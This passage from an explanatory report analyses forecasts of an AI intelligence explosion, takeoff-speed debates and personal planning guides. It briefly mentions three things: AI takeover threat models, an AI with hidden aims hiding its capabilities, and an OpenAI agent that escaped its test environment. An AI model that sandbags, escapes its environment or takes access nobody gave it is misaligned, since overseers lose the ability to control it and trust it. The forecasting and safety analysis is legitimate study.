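Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real gain per point by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They get about 9%, so on their figures the loop needs to be only about 1.7 times as strong. But this treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. If experiment compute matters as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, a fourfold labour uplift only doubles research effort. The table shows the result for several estimates of the uplift, each spread over the same 16 points.

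| Labour uplift since early 2025 | Gain in research effort | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (low end of METR's survey on value) | 1.2 times | 1% | About 15 times |
| 2 (high end of the same survey) | 1.4 times | 2% | About 7 times |
| 2.5 (Kwa) | 1.6 times | 3% | About 5 times |
| 4 (Anthropic's March poll) | 2 times | 4% | About 3.5 times |
| 10 (Cotra) | 3.2 times | 7% | About 2 times |

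Naam's range of 5 to 10 corresponds to a labour uplift of about 1.6 to 2.7. He may have used different inputs, but these were sensible numbers in September. The answers from OpenAI's researchers support the same conclusion. Giving up 30% of compute is equivalent to about 17% in research effort, which is roughly the effect the model requires from a one-point improvement. The newest AI models are several points better than GPT-5.2.

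The most important assumption is that each new point will help researchers about as much as the average point has since early 2025. This may well be false. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that the gain per point has recently been rising.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives a reason to expect a sudden jump by comparing AI research with mathematics (Smith, 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will go the same way because its results can also be checked. The comparison is weak on cost, because a computer can check a proof cheaply, but testing a new training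 method may require a very large and expensive run.

### Do METR's findings change Naam's answer?

One of Naam's arguments, in Smith's summary, was that the rate of AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That is now hard to argue about progress at Anthropic. The evidence supports his other arguments better. OpenAI's data still show AI automating only short pieces of research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last, even though progress has accelerated.

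The last row of the table gives a rough answer about the factor of 5 to 10. If Cotra's tenfold uplift is right, the gap shrinks to about 2 but doesn't close. The gap is probably larger than 2, because the uplift comes from internal models that are more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Looking only at recent months gives a similar result. Anthropic's staff put their uplift at about 4 in March and 12 in October. The two polls were very different, but taken at face value they imply that labour uplift tripled. The models had been gaining roughly a point a month since early 2025. At that rate they gained about seven points between the polls, so tripling labour raised research effort by about 8% per point, around half of what the loop requires. If the models improved faster, the gain per point was smaller. It reaches 15% only if researchers can do three times as much work without any more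 compute for experiments.

A higher value of r would change the conclusion. If r is 1.89, the highest of the central estimates, the loop needs only about 8% a point, and Anthropic's polls would put it right at that threshold. The published data don't rule out a value that high. Naam's figure and the ones here all come from multiplying three uncertain numbers, so none of them deserves much confidence.

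Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reaches a similar view in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) by dividing the loop into three links: a better model must add research labour, that labour must add to total research effort, and that effort must produce a better model. He thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second looks only slightly stronger to him, because the report is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute, but not against the view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks the third link is a bit stronger.

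Davidson also answers people who doubt that AI caused the acceleration. If progress doubled without much more help from AI, then a given amount of research effort must be producing more progress than anyone thought, which strengthens a different part of the feedback loop. To avoid this conclusion, doubters would have to show that some other input, such as hiring or experiment compute, also grew faster. Tadepalli's point about compute is therefore the most important objection, and Anthropic could settle it by publishing how fast its experiment compute grew.

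### Where the two sides talk past each other

Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers. Cotra and Naam mostly answer different questions. She calculates how much AI is helping now, and he calculates whether that help grows fast enough to keep the loop going. AI could be providing a tenfold uplift even if the loop is fading.

Many forecasts for 2027 don't depend on a runaway. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) that year, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best researchers without AI. One of their methods extends the recent pace of progress with no further speed-up and still gives a date before the end of 2027. These forecasts could therefore be right even if the loop is weak, so the arrival of an SAR in 2027 wouldn't prove that the loop was strong.

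Tadepalli also distinguishes the automation of AI research, which METR studied, from the claim that an SAR would soon lead to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. That further step may require data from fields where answers are slow or hard to check. METR's report doesn't address it, so the report gives people who already expected progress to stall at that stage no reason to change their minds.

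On the evidence so far, Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. The feedback loop looks stronger than it did in September, but it is still too weak to sustain itself under most reasonable assumptions. As Davidson says, it could go either way.

### What would tell a step from compounding growth?

When Mythos appeared in the spring, Todd listed some ordinary explanations for its high scores. They might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up on tests where it had lagged. It might also have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. The later models make a fluke unlikely, but they don't rule out that Anthropic moved to a faster pace once and has stayed there. The following observations would help to distinguish that single speed-up from a runaway by late 2027.

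| What to measure | After a one-time step | If growth is compounding |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's index, including unreleased models | Stays near twice the old pace or drifts back down | Climbs to three times the old pace or more |
| The same pace, after allowing for growth in staff and experiment compute | Flat | Still rising |
| Experiment compute that researchers would give up for a model one point better | Well below a quarter | A quarter or more |
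| Progress when the supply of new chips slows | Slows with it | Keeps accelerating |

The pace of the index is the easiest measure to follow but the least precise. METR's interval for the past year ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a rise from 2 to 2.5 would be indistinguishable from noise. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the index, which could hide an acceleration altogether.

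The question about giving up compute would be more informative. A 15% gain in research effort is worth about a quarter of a team's experiment compute, if labour and compute matter equally. A company could ask its researchers this question about each new model, compared with the previous one, and see whether the amount of compute they would give up per point was rising. The answers would still be opinions, so a better test would be to give the new model to randomly chosen teams first, though companies in a race may not want to hold it back from the other teams.

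Other signs are easier to see from outside but harder to interpret. Todd suggests watching the price of renting AI chips, which had usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months early in 2026. If AI systems that do research are becoming very valuable, companies should bid up the price of the chips they run on. But ordinary customers who want more AI also push up the price. If one company's lead grew, that would also fit with compounding, but the lead could stay the same if several companies were compounding at once.

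## How fast could a takeoff be, and why do forecasters disagree?

Forecasters who disagree about the speed of takeoff are often measuring different things. Some measure how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it, while others measure how suddenly AI changes the economy. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call these the speeds of takeoff in capabilities and in impact. A takeoff can be slow by one measure and fast by the other, and you can't infer from either when it will start.

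### What counts as fast?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long the technology takes to advance. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Governments could debate and found new institutions during a slow takeoff, but the outcome of a fast one would depend on what people had already prepared. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, points out that writers rarely make clear what would count as a takeoff having happened.

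Paul Christiano, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI and for the US government, suggested a test that uses economic statistics instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even his slow takeoff would bring far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

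A takeoff can be fast by this test without any sudden jump in technology. Suppose AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows at a steady rate, while everything else grows by 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, world output grows by about 119% in the four years before it first doubles in a single year, so the takeoff is slow. If the AI part quadruples every year, output grows by only 67% in the equivalent four years, so the takeoff is fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes the same effect, in which AI hardly shows up in GDP until it is about to transform the economy.

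The word "slow" also misleads people about dates. Christiano's slow takeoff is a smooth one, and *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that it would probably finish sooner than a fast takeoff, since useful AI would be available earlier to help with later research. Someone who expects a slow takeoff might therefore expect superintelligence in 2030, while someone who expects a fast one might expect it to arrive suddenly in 2060.

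### One system or many?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagreed mainly about whether one AI system could pull far ahead of everyone else or many would improve together.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to make better tools, keeping the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for computer tools that would help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of the century years before almost anyone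 else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools never made his team radically more productive. Hanson thought this was because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also expected one competitor to beat the rest by a wide margin if success depended on a few crucial design choices, and by a narrow one if competitors could easily copy each other. He thought the winners in farming and industry had gained smaller leads than the winners in earlier innovations, mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

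Yudkowsky replied that earlier feedback loops had not improved whatever was making the improvements. Evolution produced better animals but hardly changed as a process, and scientists make their discoveries with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Engelbart invented the computer mouse, but it did not make him more intelligent. An AI that could redesign itself would become a better designer.

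In *Hard takeoff*, a post from the same debate, Yudkowsky concluded that such a loop should either peter out quickly or explode. He argued that a takeoff would last years or decades only if returns diminished at almost exactly the right rate.

In the economists' standard model, a fairly wide range of values for the returns parameter gives progress on a human timescale. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, ten doublings take just over three years when the parameter is 1.2, and about twelve years when it is 0.8. Three of the five central estimates that Tadepalli collected fall between those values, so progress at such a pace wouldn't be a strange coincidence.

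Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's theory fitted history badly. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than anything people did later, with much smaller jumps for writing and science. But the last three big jumps Hanson could identify came with the first humans, farming and industry, and seemed similar in size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He added that an AI able to rewrite itself might still lack the wisdom to do it well.

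Later developments have partly contradicted both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than the technology for copying brains. Yudkowsky described an AI that rewrites its own source code, but modern models consist mostly of numbers set by training, so an AI building a better successor has to run experiments much as people do.

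Hanson has so far been more accurate about whether one system would pull ahead, since several companies have stayed within months of each other. Information also still leaks. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their algorithmic research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). But one company could still pull far ahead later. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

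### Christiano's case for continuous change

Christiano argued for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. He starts from the premise that before anyone builds an impressive machine, someone can usually build a slightly worse one that is still useful. So AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. The mediocre version would already speed up research and change the economy, so the explosive stage would begin in a world that was already changing quickly. Scott Alexander recounts Christiano's later argument with Yudkowsky in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

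Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the human brain. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, but the second led to mathematics and nuclear weapons.

Christiano answered that natural selection had hardly favoured scientific ability in chimpanzees, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find the easy gains early. Alexander compares the chimpanzees to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales would soar once it opened one, but profit-seeking businesses rarely overlook something so obvious.

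Yudkowsky also doubted that smooth progress would look smooth to people at the time. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ triples every year, which leads only to a minor paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15 but completely changes society in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Regulators might also keep useful AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market for years, and an AI with hidden aims might pretend to be less capable than it was, so economic growth could look ordinary until very late.

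AI Impacts agreed with Christiano about sudden jumps in progress. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, it found no convincing argument that a large jump was more likely in AI than in other technologies, where such jumps are extremely rare, though it called the question open.

Christiano was right that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. AI has been helping with AI research for at least a year, and people still choose the problems. His prediction of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, is more doubtful. If the first one-year doubling happened in 2030, output would also have to double between the start of 2026 and the end of 2029. If growth stayed near 3% through 2027, it would then have to average about 37% a year in 2028 and 2029.

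So if superintelligence arrives within a few years and quickly transforms the economy, the takeoff will probably be fast by Christiano's test. It could still be moderate by Bostrom's if the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes a year or two. Christiano told Alexander that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Models based on compute

Much of that argument consisted of competing analogies to the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tried to calculate an answer. He timed takeoff from the point where AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could automate all of them, so his takeoff starts well before Bostrom's.

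The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the quality of the software. At its simplest,

length of takeoff = gap in effective compute ÷ speed of crossing it

1. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI able to do 20% of them. That is four factors of ten, though anything from one to eight seemed plausible to him.
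2. With only people doing the research, effective compute grows by about half a factor of ten a year, so the gap takes eight years to cross.
3. A more careful treatment of bottlenecks raises this to about twelve years.
4. Help from AI, both with research and in earning money for more chips, brings it down to about five.
5. After thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the median is about three years. One simulation in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than twelve years.

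Davidson then expected AI to go from matching human professionals to superintelligence in less than a year, because AI that matched professionals would multiply research effort more than tenfold. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the one next to it but the slope is still steep.

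In the model, takeoff also tends to be faster if human-level AI is easy to build. Less distance would remain to human-level AI, and the gap can't be larger than that distance. Companies would also reach the 20% mark while using only a small share of the world's chips, so they could cross much of the gap just by buying more.

Later models focus on the software loop. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress at least ten. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the path into milestones, estimates how long people would take to reach each one without AI's help, and then adjusts for how much AI would speed up the work. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a stretch that would take people four years takes about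 five months. The forecast depends heavily on that speed-up, and forecasters had very little data on it until 2026.

### Why the AI Futures Project expects 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months. Through most of 2026 it focused on when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its median dates moved steadily closer in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and then in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

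| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August they favoured a method simple enough to do by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He thought this gain was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would require a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Lifland was much less certain than the medians suggest. He gave a one in ten chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and the same chance that it would take until after 2070.

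METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecasts sharply. In November, they all expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would be better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, at 35–65% before 2028.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
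|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
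| Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date, in February, comes from the least secure method. Their full model simulates many possible futures. After METR's report, they kept only those in which AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even their most aggressive version had given that less than a 4% chance, so the February date depends on a small and unusual set of simulations. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

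When a measurement is this far from a model's prediction, the measurement may be wrong too. Suppose the speed-up really did have a 4% chance beforehand, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. METR's report would then raise the probability only to 25%. Those figures are invented. The group had good reason to distrust its own model, so its starting point should probably have been higher than 4%. But it reached no strong conclusion about why the model had failed, which makes the adjusted version harder to trust.

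The simpler methods avoid that problem, but they mostly extrapolate from about a year of data, much of it from one company and some of it from employees' guesses about themselves. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each used separate data.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He thinks people were right to move their forecasts earlier after METR's report, though he worries that some went too far. He also thinks they should have made much of the change months before, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving.

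### Christiano's estimate of takeover within a year

In November 2026 Christiano, the best-known gradualist, gave one of the most urgent forecasts. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development stayed on its current path. He described the risk of an AI takeover in the same period as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, but that figure is not limited to the next year.

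Dividing Christiano's 10% by his one in three would not give how often he thinks superintelligence leads to takeover, because he gave the one in three on the assumption that nobody slows down, while the 10% seems to include the possibility that somebody does. Both figures are his judgements rather than calculations from a model.

Constantin says he changed his mind partly because of METR's report and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. An AI can check its own mathematics, so those results are weaker evidence about work where nobody can tell for months, or ever, whether it has succeeded.

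### From AI research to everything else

An SAR is superhuman at one job. The AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which implies that it expects the step from SAR to TED-AI to take months. Tadepalli points out that the group's model treats this step as just another milestone in AI research, an assumption that forecasters with later dates usually dispute.

Suppose human researchers would need ten years to get from one to the other, and an SAR makes research ten times as fast. If the step requires only research, it takes one year. If half of the ten years is spent waiting for things an SAR can't speed up, such as clinical trials or robots practising in real factories, the step takes five and a half years. Making research a hundred times as fast would save only about five more months.

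Slow or unclear feedback could delay AI progress on some tasks. A model can practise AI research inside a data centre because every training run ends in a score. Running a company or negotiating a treaty may take years to produce a result, that result could have many causes, and records of what people tried are often private. Some work depends on judgement that experts recognize but can't easily score. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck in such "fuzzy" tasks plausible, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. Davidson's 2023 model couldn't capture this bottleneck because it left out data and training environments.

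Kokotajlo replied to this kind of objection while debating Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than a person needs, to disappear fairly quickly once AI has taken over AI research. AI would then learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. That would shorten the wait for data, but it would not shorten a two-year drug trial.

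Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that better software could keep speeding up research without more chips or outside data. He gives a software-driven intelligence explosion of this kind a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He still expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

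Patel's view is between theirs. He has argued for a year and a half that AI's poor ability to learn on the job limits its usefulness, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030.

The objection is stronger against forecasts of full automation than against forecasts of takeover. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. An AI that was excellent at hacking and planning wouldn't need to be able to do jobs such as nursing to take over. Someone could therefore consistently expect most jobs to last until 2040 and worry about losing control of AI much sooner.

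*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the idea that AI could reach a point where people can no longer control it. It distinguishes an AI's capabilities from its power, which depends greatly on how people design the environment around it. This distinction is a good reason not to infer effects on society directly from test scores. It is less reassuring when an AI takes access nobody meant to give it, as the OpenAI agent did when it escaped from its test environment in July.

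| Who | What they expect | Premise on which it turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2008 | Many systems improve together over decades | Progress needs thousands of small insights, which spread |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One system pulls ahead, within hours to a few years | An AI that redesigns itself escapes the limits on earlier feedback loops |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output probably doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Slightly worse AI comes first and is already very useful |
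| Davidson, 2023 | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, then under a year to superintelligence | Enough effective compute will do it, without a shortage of data |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027; 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 | METR's speed-up is real, and skill at AI research carries over to other work |
| Christiano, November 2026 | About a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and about a 10% risk of takeover | Training inside data centres is enough to produce AI that people can't control |
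| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under a 50% chance of an SAR in 2027 | The acceleration is real, but small changes in its rate move the date a lot |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence by 2030 | AI's weakness at learning on the job is temporary |
| Tadepalli, November 2026 | Superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely | More experiment compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up |
| Erdil, November 2026 | 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years; full automation around 2040 | Better software can't make up for fixed chips and outside data for long |

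## How can a person plan for futures this different?

In November 2026 Christiano put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three, while Erdil expected full automation around 2040. Several economists, bloggers and researchers have written guides for people who have to decide whether to move house or change career before they know who is right.

The guides often contradict each other. *Planning for the End of the Era* (Fox, 2011) traced such contradictions to the different meanings of "singularity". If you expect accelerating change, it makes sense to invest, because capital will gain value as computers replace workers. If you expect an event horizon, you have little reason to save, since money may be worthless afterward. If you expect an intelligence explosion, your pension matters just as little, but it may be worth giving time and money to make the first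 superintelligent machine safe.

### What the guides recommend

James Miller, an economist at Smith College, wrote an early book-length guide, *Singularity Rising* (2012). *James D. Miller on Singularity Rising* (Danaylov, 2013) lists some of the futures the book considers. In one, people merge with machines and become nearly immortal. In another, billions of cheap AIs push wages down to almost nothing while investors grow rich. Hanson's *Miller's Singularity Rising* points out that Miller never says which path is likely or when it might happen, yet gives personal advice as if something will happen in his readers' lifetimes. Miller later put the chance of immortality at 10% and the chance that AI shoves humanity aside at 90%, according to Khan's *James Miller*.

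Mowshowitz (2023) answers readers' questions one by one in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*. He mainly argues that a normal life is worth living even if you think doom is very likely. *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, covers savings, citizenship and where to live. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), by John-Clark Levin, is the most recent of the four. Levin puts the chance of AGI above 50% before 2030 and above 80% before 2037.

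| Guide | Money | Work | Health and family | Public action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller | Expects the usual models of saving and investing to become obsolete | Expects people to change career every five years or so | Has used neurofeedback and other methods to improve his own thinking | Sees preventing catastrophe as a public good that private firms undersupply |
| Mowshowitz | Keep saving; avoid large debts other than a mortgage | Keep your job for now and learn to use AI well | Stay healthy; have children | Try to improve the odds, but beware of ending up making AI more capable |
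| Todd | Build up significant savings; consider long-term, fixed-rate debt | Get as close to AI as possible, or as far from it | Exercise, see friends, and find a safe place outside the city | Prepare yourself, which may also leave you better able to help |
| Levin | Spend more now, but keep an emergency fund | Build relationships and people skills | Avoid dangerous habits; don't rush into having children; see elderly relatives | Care for the environment without going overboard, since AGI will bring better tools |

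There are also checklists for AI-related disasters, such as cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They mostly suggest modest supplies and strong ties with other people.

Some of the disagreements come from picturing different futures. Todd likes the idea of living in the countryside, where he thinks he would be less stressed and a bit safer from a biological or nuclear threat. *How I'm preparing for AGI and ASI* recommends a technology-centred region instead, because cities like Shanghai and Los Angeles will probably get humanoid robots first. The countryside is the better choice if the main danger is a pandemic, and a city is better if the main problem is a long wait for useful robots.

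### Where preparation makes a difference

In the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025), Todd said you should plan for futures where your actions can change what happens to you. For example, wages might collapse while money still bought valuable things, or an attack might shut down essential services for a fortnight. He also discussed the view that nothing you do for yourself matters because the future will bring either "death or abundance", so you will either die anyway or have more than you need. Todd accepted that this might be right, but said you should still plan for the other futures unless you think these two are something like 99% likely.

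The reasoning comes down to a short formula:

value of a step = p × B − C

Here p is the chance of a future in which the step helps, B is how much it helps there, and C is its cost. You pay the cost in every future, including those where the step makes no difference. So if a step helps in one future out of ten, it has to be worth more than ten times its cost in that future. A £300 box of supplies would have to be worth over £3,000 in an emergency, which is easy to believe if the shops are shut. A £50,000 move to the country would have to be worth over £500,000.

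Todd says you should focus entirely on the futures you can affect. That is good advice for choosing between two preparations, but it doesn't tell you how much to prepare. For that you need at least a rough idea of p, which the guides seldom give. In *Rational retirement plans*, a reader of Mowshowitz's advice on saving complains about this omission, asking which futures make savings useful and how likely they are.

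Levin's first recommendation, to take the family trip to Italy now, relies on the futures that Todd sets aside. Going now is better at both extremes, because the family may not be alive to travel in 2040 if AGI goes badly, and if it goes well they will be so much richer that the money they saved will hardly matter. Much of the disagreement between Levin and Todd is about how likely the futures in between are, and how useful money would be in them.

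Mowshowitz gives more weight to the possibility that life stays fairly normal. Preparations that require little sacrifice make no difference in that case, but people who run up debts or drift away from their friends because they expect the end will be much worse off. He adds that people who aren't ready for a normal future feel the strain long before it arrives, because they worry about it.

### Cheap, reversible and useful in several futures

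Nobody knows p with any precision. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved by about two years between January and August 2026. The natural response is to choose steps that are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities, which usually means steps that take little money or effort.

Levin suggests guarding against AI-enabled cyberattacks by copying irreplaceable photographs and documents onto drives that you keep offline. The copies would be just as useful after a burglary or a house fire. Making them takes an afternoon and doesn't commit you to anything else.

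A reversible step can be worth taking even if it looks expensive, because its real cost is only the money you can't get back. Mowshowitz points out that Americans can empty a retirement account in about a week for a 10% penalty, plus tax. Someone who saves for ten years and then sees that a crisis is close can still withdraw most of the money. *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan* recommends making the plan now, but warns that changing everything because of an uncertain prediction would be a terrible idea.

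The trouble with this rule is that the more futures a step suits, the less it has to do with AI. When a reader asked Mowshowitz for "no regrets" steps, he replied that people should have taken any such steps anyway. Exercise, savings and good friends are sensible goals, but you could choose them without having heard of an intelligence explosion. A forecast is useful for planning only if it changes what you do, for instance by changing the order of your steps or by justifying one that would otherwise be foolish.

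### When the cheap step is the wrong one

Sometimes an expensive step is worth considering because it would help enormously in one fairly likely future. Todd recommends citizenship of a country that is likely to control much of the wealth from AI, such as the United States or a close ally, because its government could share that wealth among its citizens. Emigrating is expensive and hard to undo. But if there were a 30% chance that citizenship would be worth ten times what the move cost, the expected benefit would be three times the cost. Cheaper steps can't provide citizenship, so a person who rules out everything expensive at the start would overlook this option.

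Those numbers are invented, and you can justify almost any demanding step by imagining a large enough benefit. Todd himself hasn't moved to the US. He said in the interview that moving was too much of a personal sacrifice, and that he might come to regret staying. A sensible compromise is to take the easy steps on weak evidence, but require much better evidence about both p and B before taking the demanding ones.

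Acting early can also use up options that would be worth more later. People can borrow only so much, so someone who takes out large loans now may be unable to borrow for a better use later. Someone who leaves a profession with a dramatic farewell may find it hard to return. Mowshowitz saw people burn their bridges during an earlier scare, over beliefs that he thinks spread mainly from friend to friend. He says that people repeatedly asking why you haven't burned your bridges is a really bad reason to do it.

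Waiting has the same problem, although it often looks cautious. Levin says people should see their grandparents now, because most people in their eighties and nineties won't live long enough to benefit from longevity medicine. His advice not to rush into having children depends on much better fertility treatment arriving in the 2030s. If it doesn't arrive, a couple who waited to keep their options open may no longer be able to have children.

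Todd suggests starting with goals that have a deadline, such as immigration or a career move that may become impossible later. He draws on his experience of COVID-19, when he moved to the countryside in time and had a much more pleasant year than he would have had in London. But 80,000 Hours, which he was running, finished its material on how people could help slightly too late to get much attention. He thinks finishing it a week earlier would have made it far more useful.

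### A plan for 2027 and for much later

In November 2026, Mowshowitz proposed a test for plans. A plan fails if it assumes more time than we would have if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it depends on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He was mainly discussing what humanity should do about superintelligence, but a household can apply the same test to its own plans.

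Emigrating to gain citizenship works badly if AI arrives early. Todd estimated that it would take about five to seven years from arriving in the US on a work visa, if everything went well, so somebody who moved at the end of 2026 could not expect citizenship before the end of 2031. He hopes that a country wouldn't expel long-standing foreign workers in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which he expects to last several years, but immigration policy may be hard to predict at such a strange time.

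Spending all your savings by 2030 works out badly if AI arrives late. So does taking out a loan due in 2033, an example from Mowshowitz's 2023 guide. If the world hasn't ended by then, the borrower has to repay it. Anyone who intends to repay must start preparing now, and so gains little by borrowing.

Levin advises people to spend now, but even his confident forecast leaves up to a one in five chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2037. On those probabilities, his advice would fail the test if he didn't also warn against short-sighted hedonism and maxed-out credit cards and endorse an emergency fund.

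A plan can work for both an early date and a late one without being the best for either. A couple in their thirties might visit their parents this year, keep paying into their pensions and hold six months' spending in cash. If everything changes in 2027, they will have made the visit and have some cash available, but will have wasted a year of pension contributions. If little changes until 2050, they will have their pensions. A couple who planned for only one date could do better if they were right about it, but would do much worse if they were wrong.

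### The RAND pension

People have faced this kind of choice before. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, joined the RAND Corporation full-time in June 1959 and worked there on nuclear strategy. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes his recollection that he and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, both turned down RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan. They were in their late twenties, and neither believed he had a chance of collecting. Ellsberg was describing only himself and Enthoven, though Mowshowitz tells the story as if it were true of RAND's employees in general.

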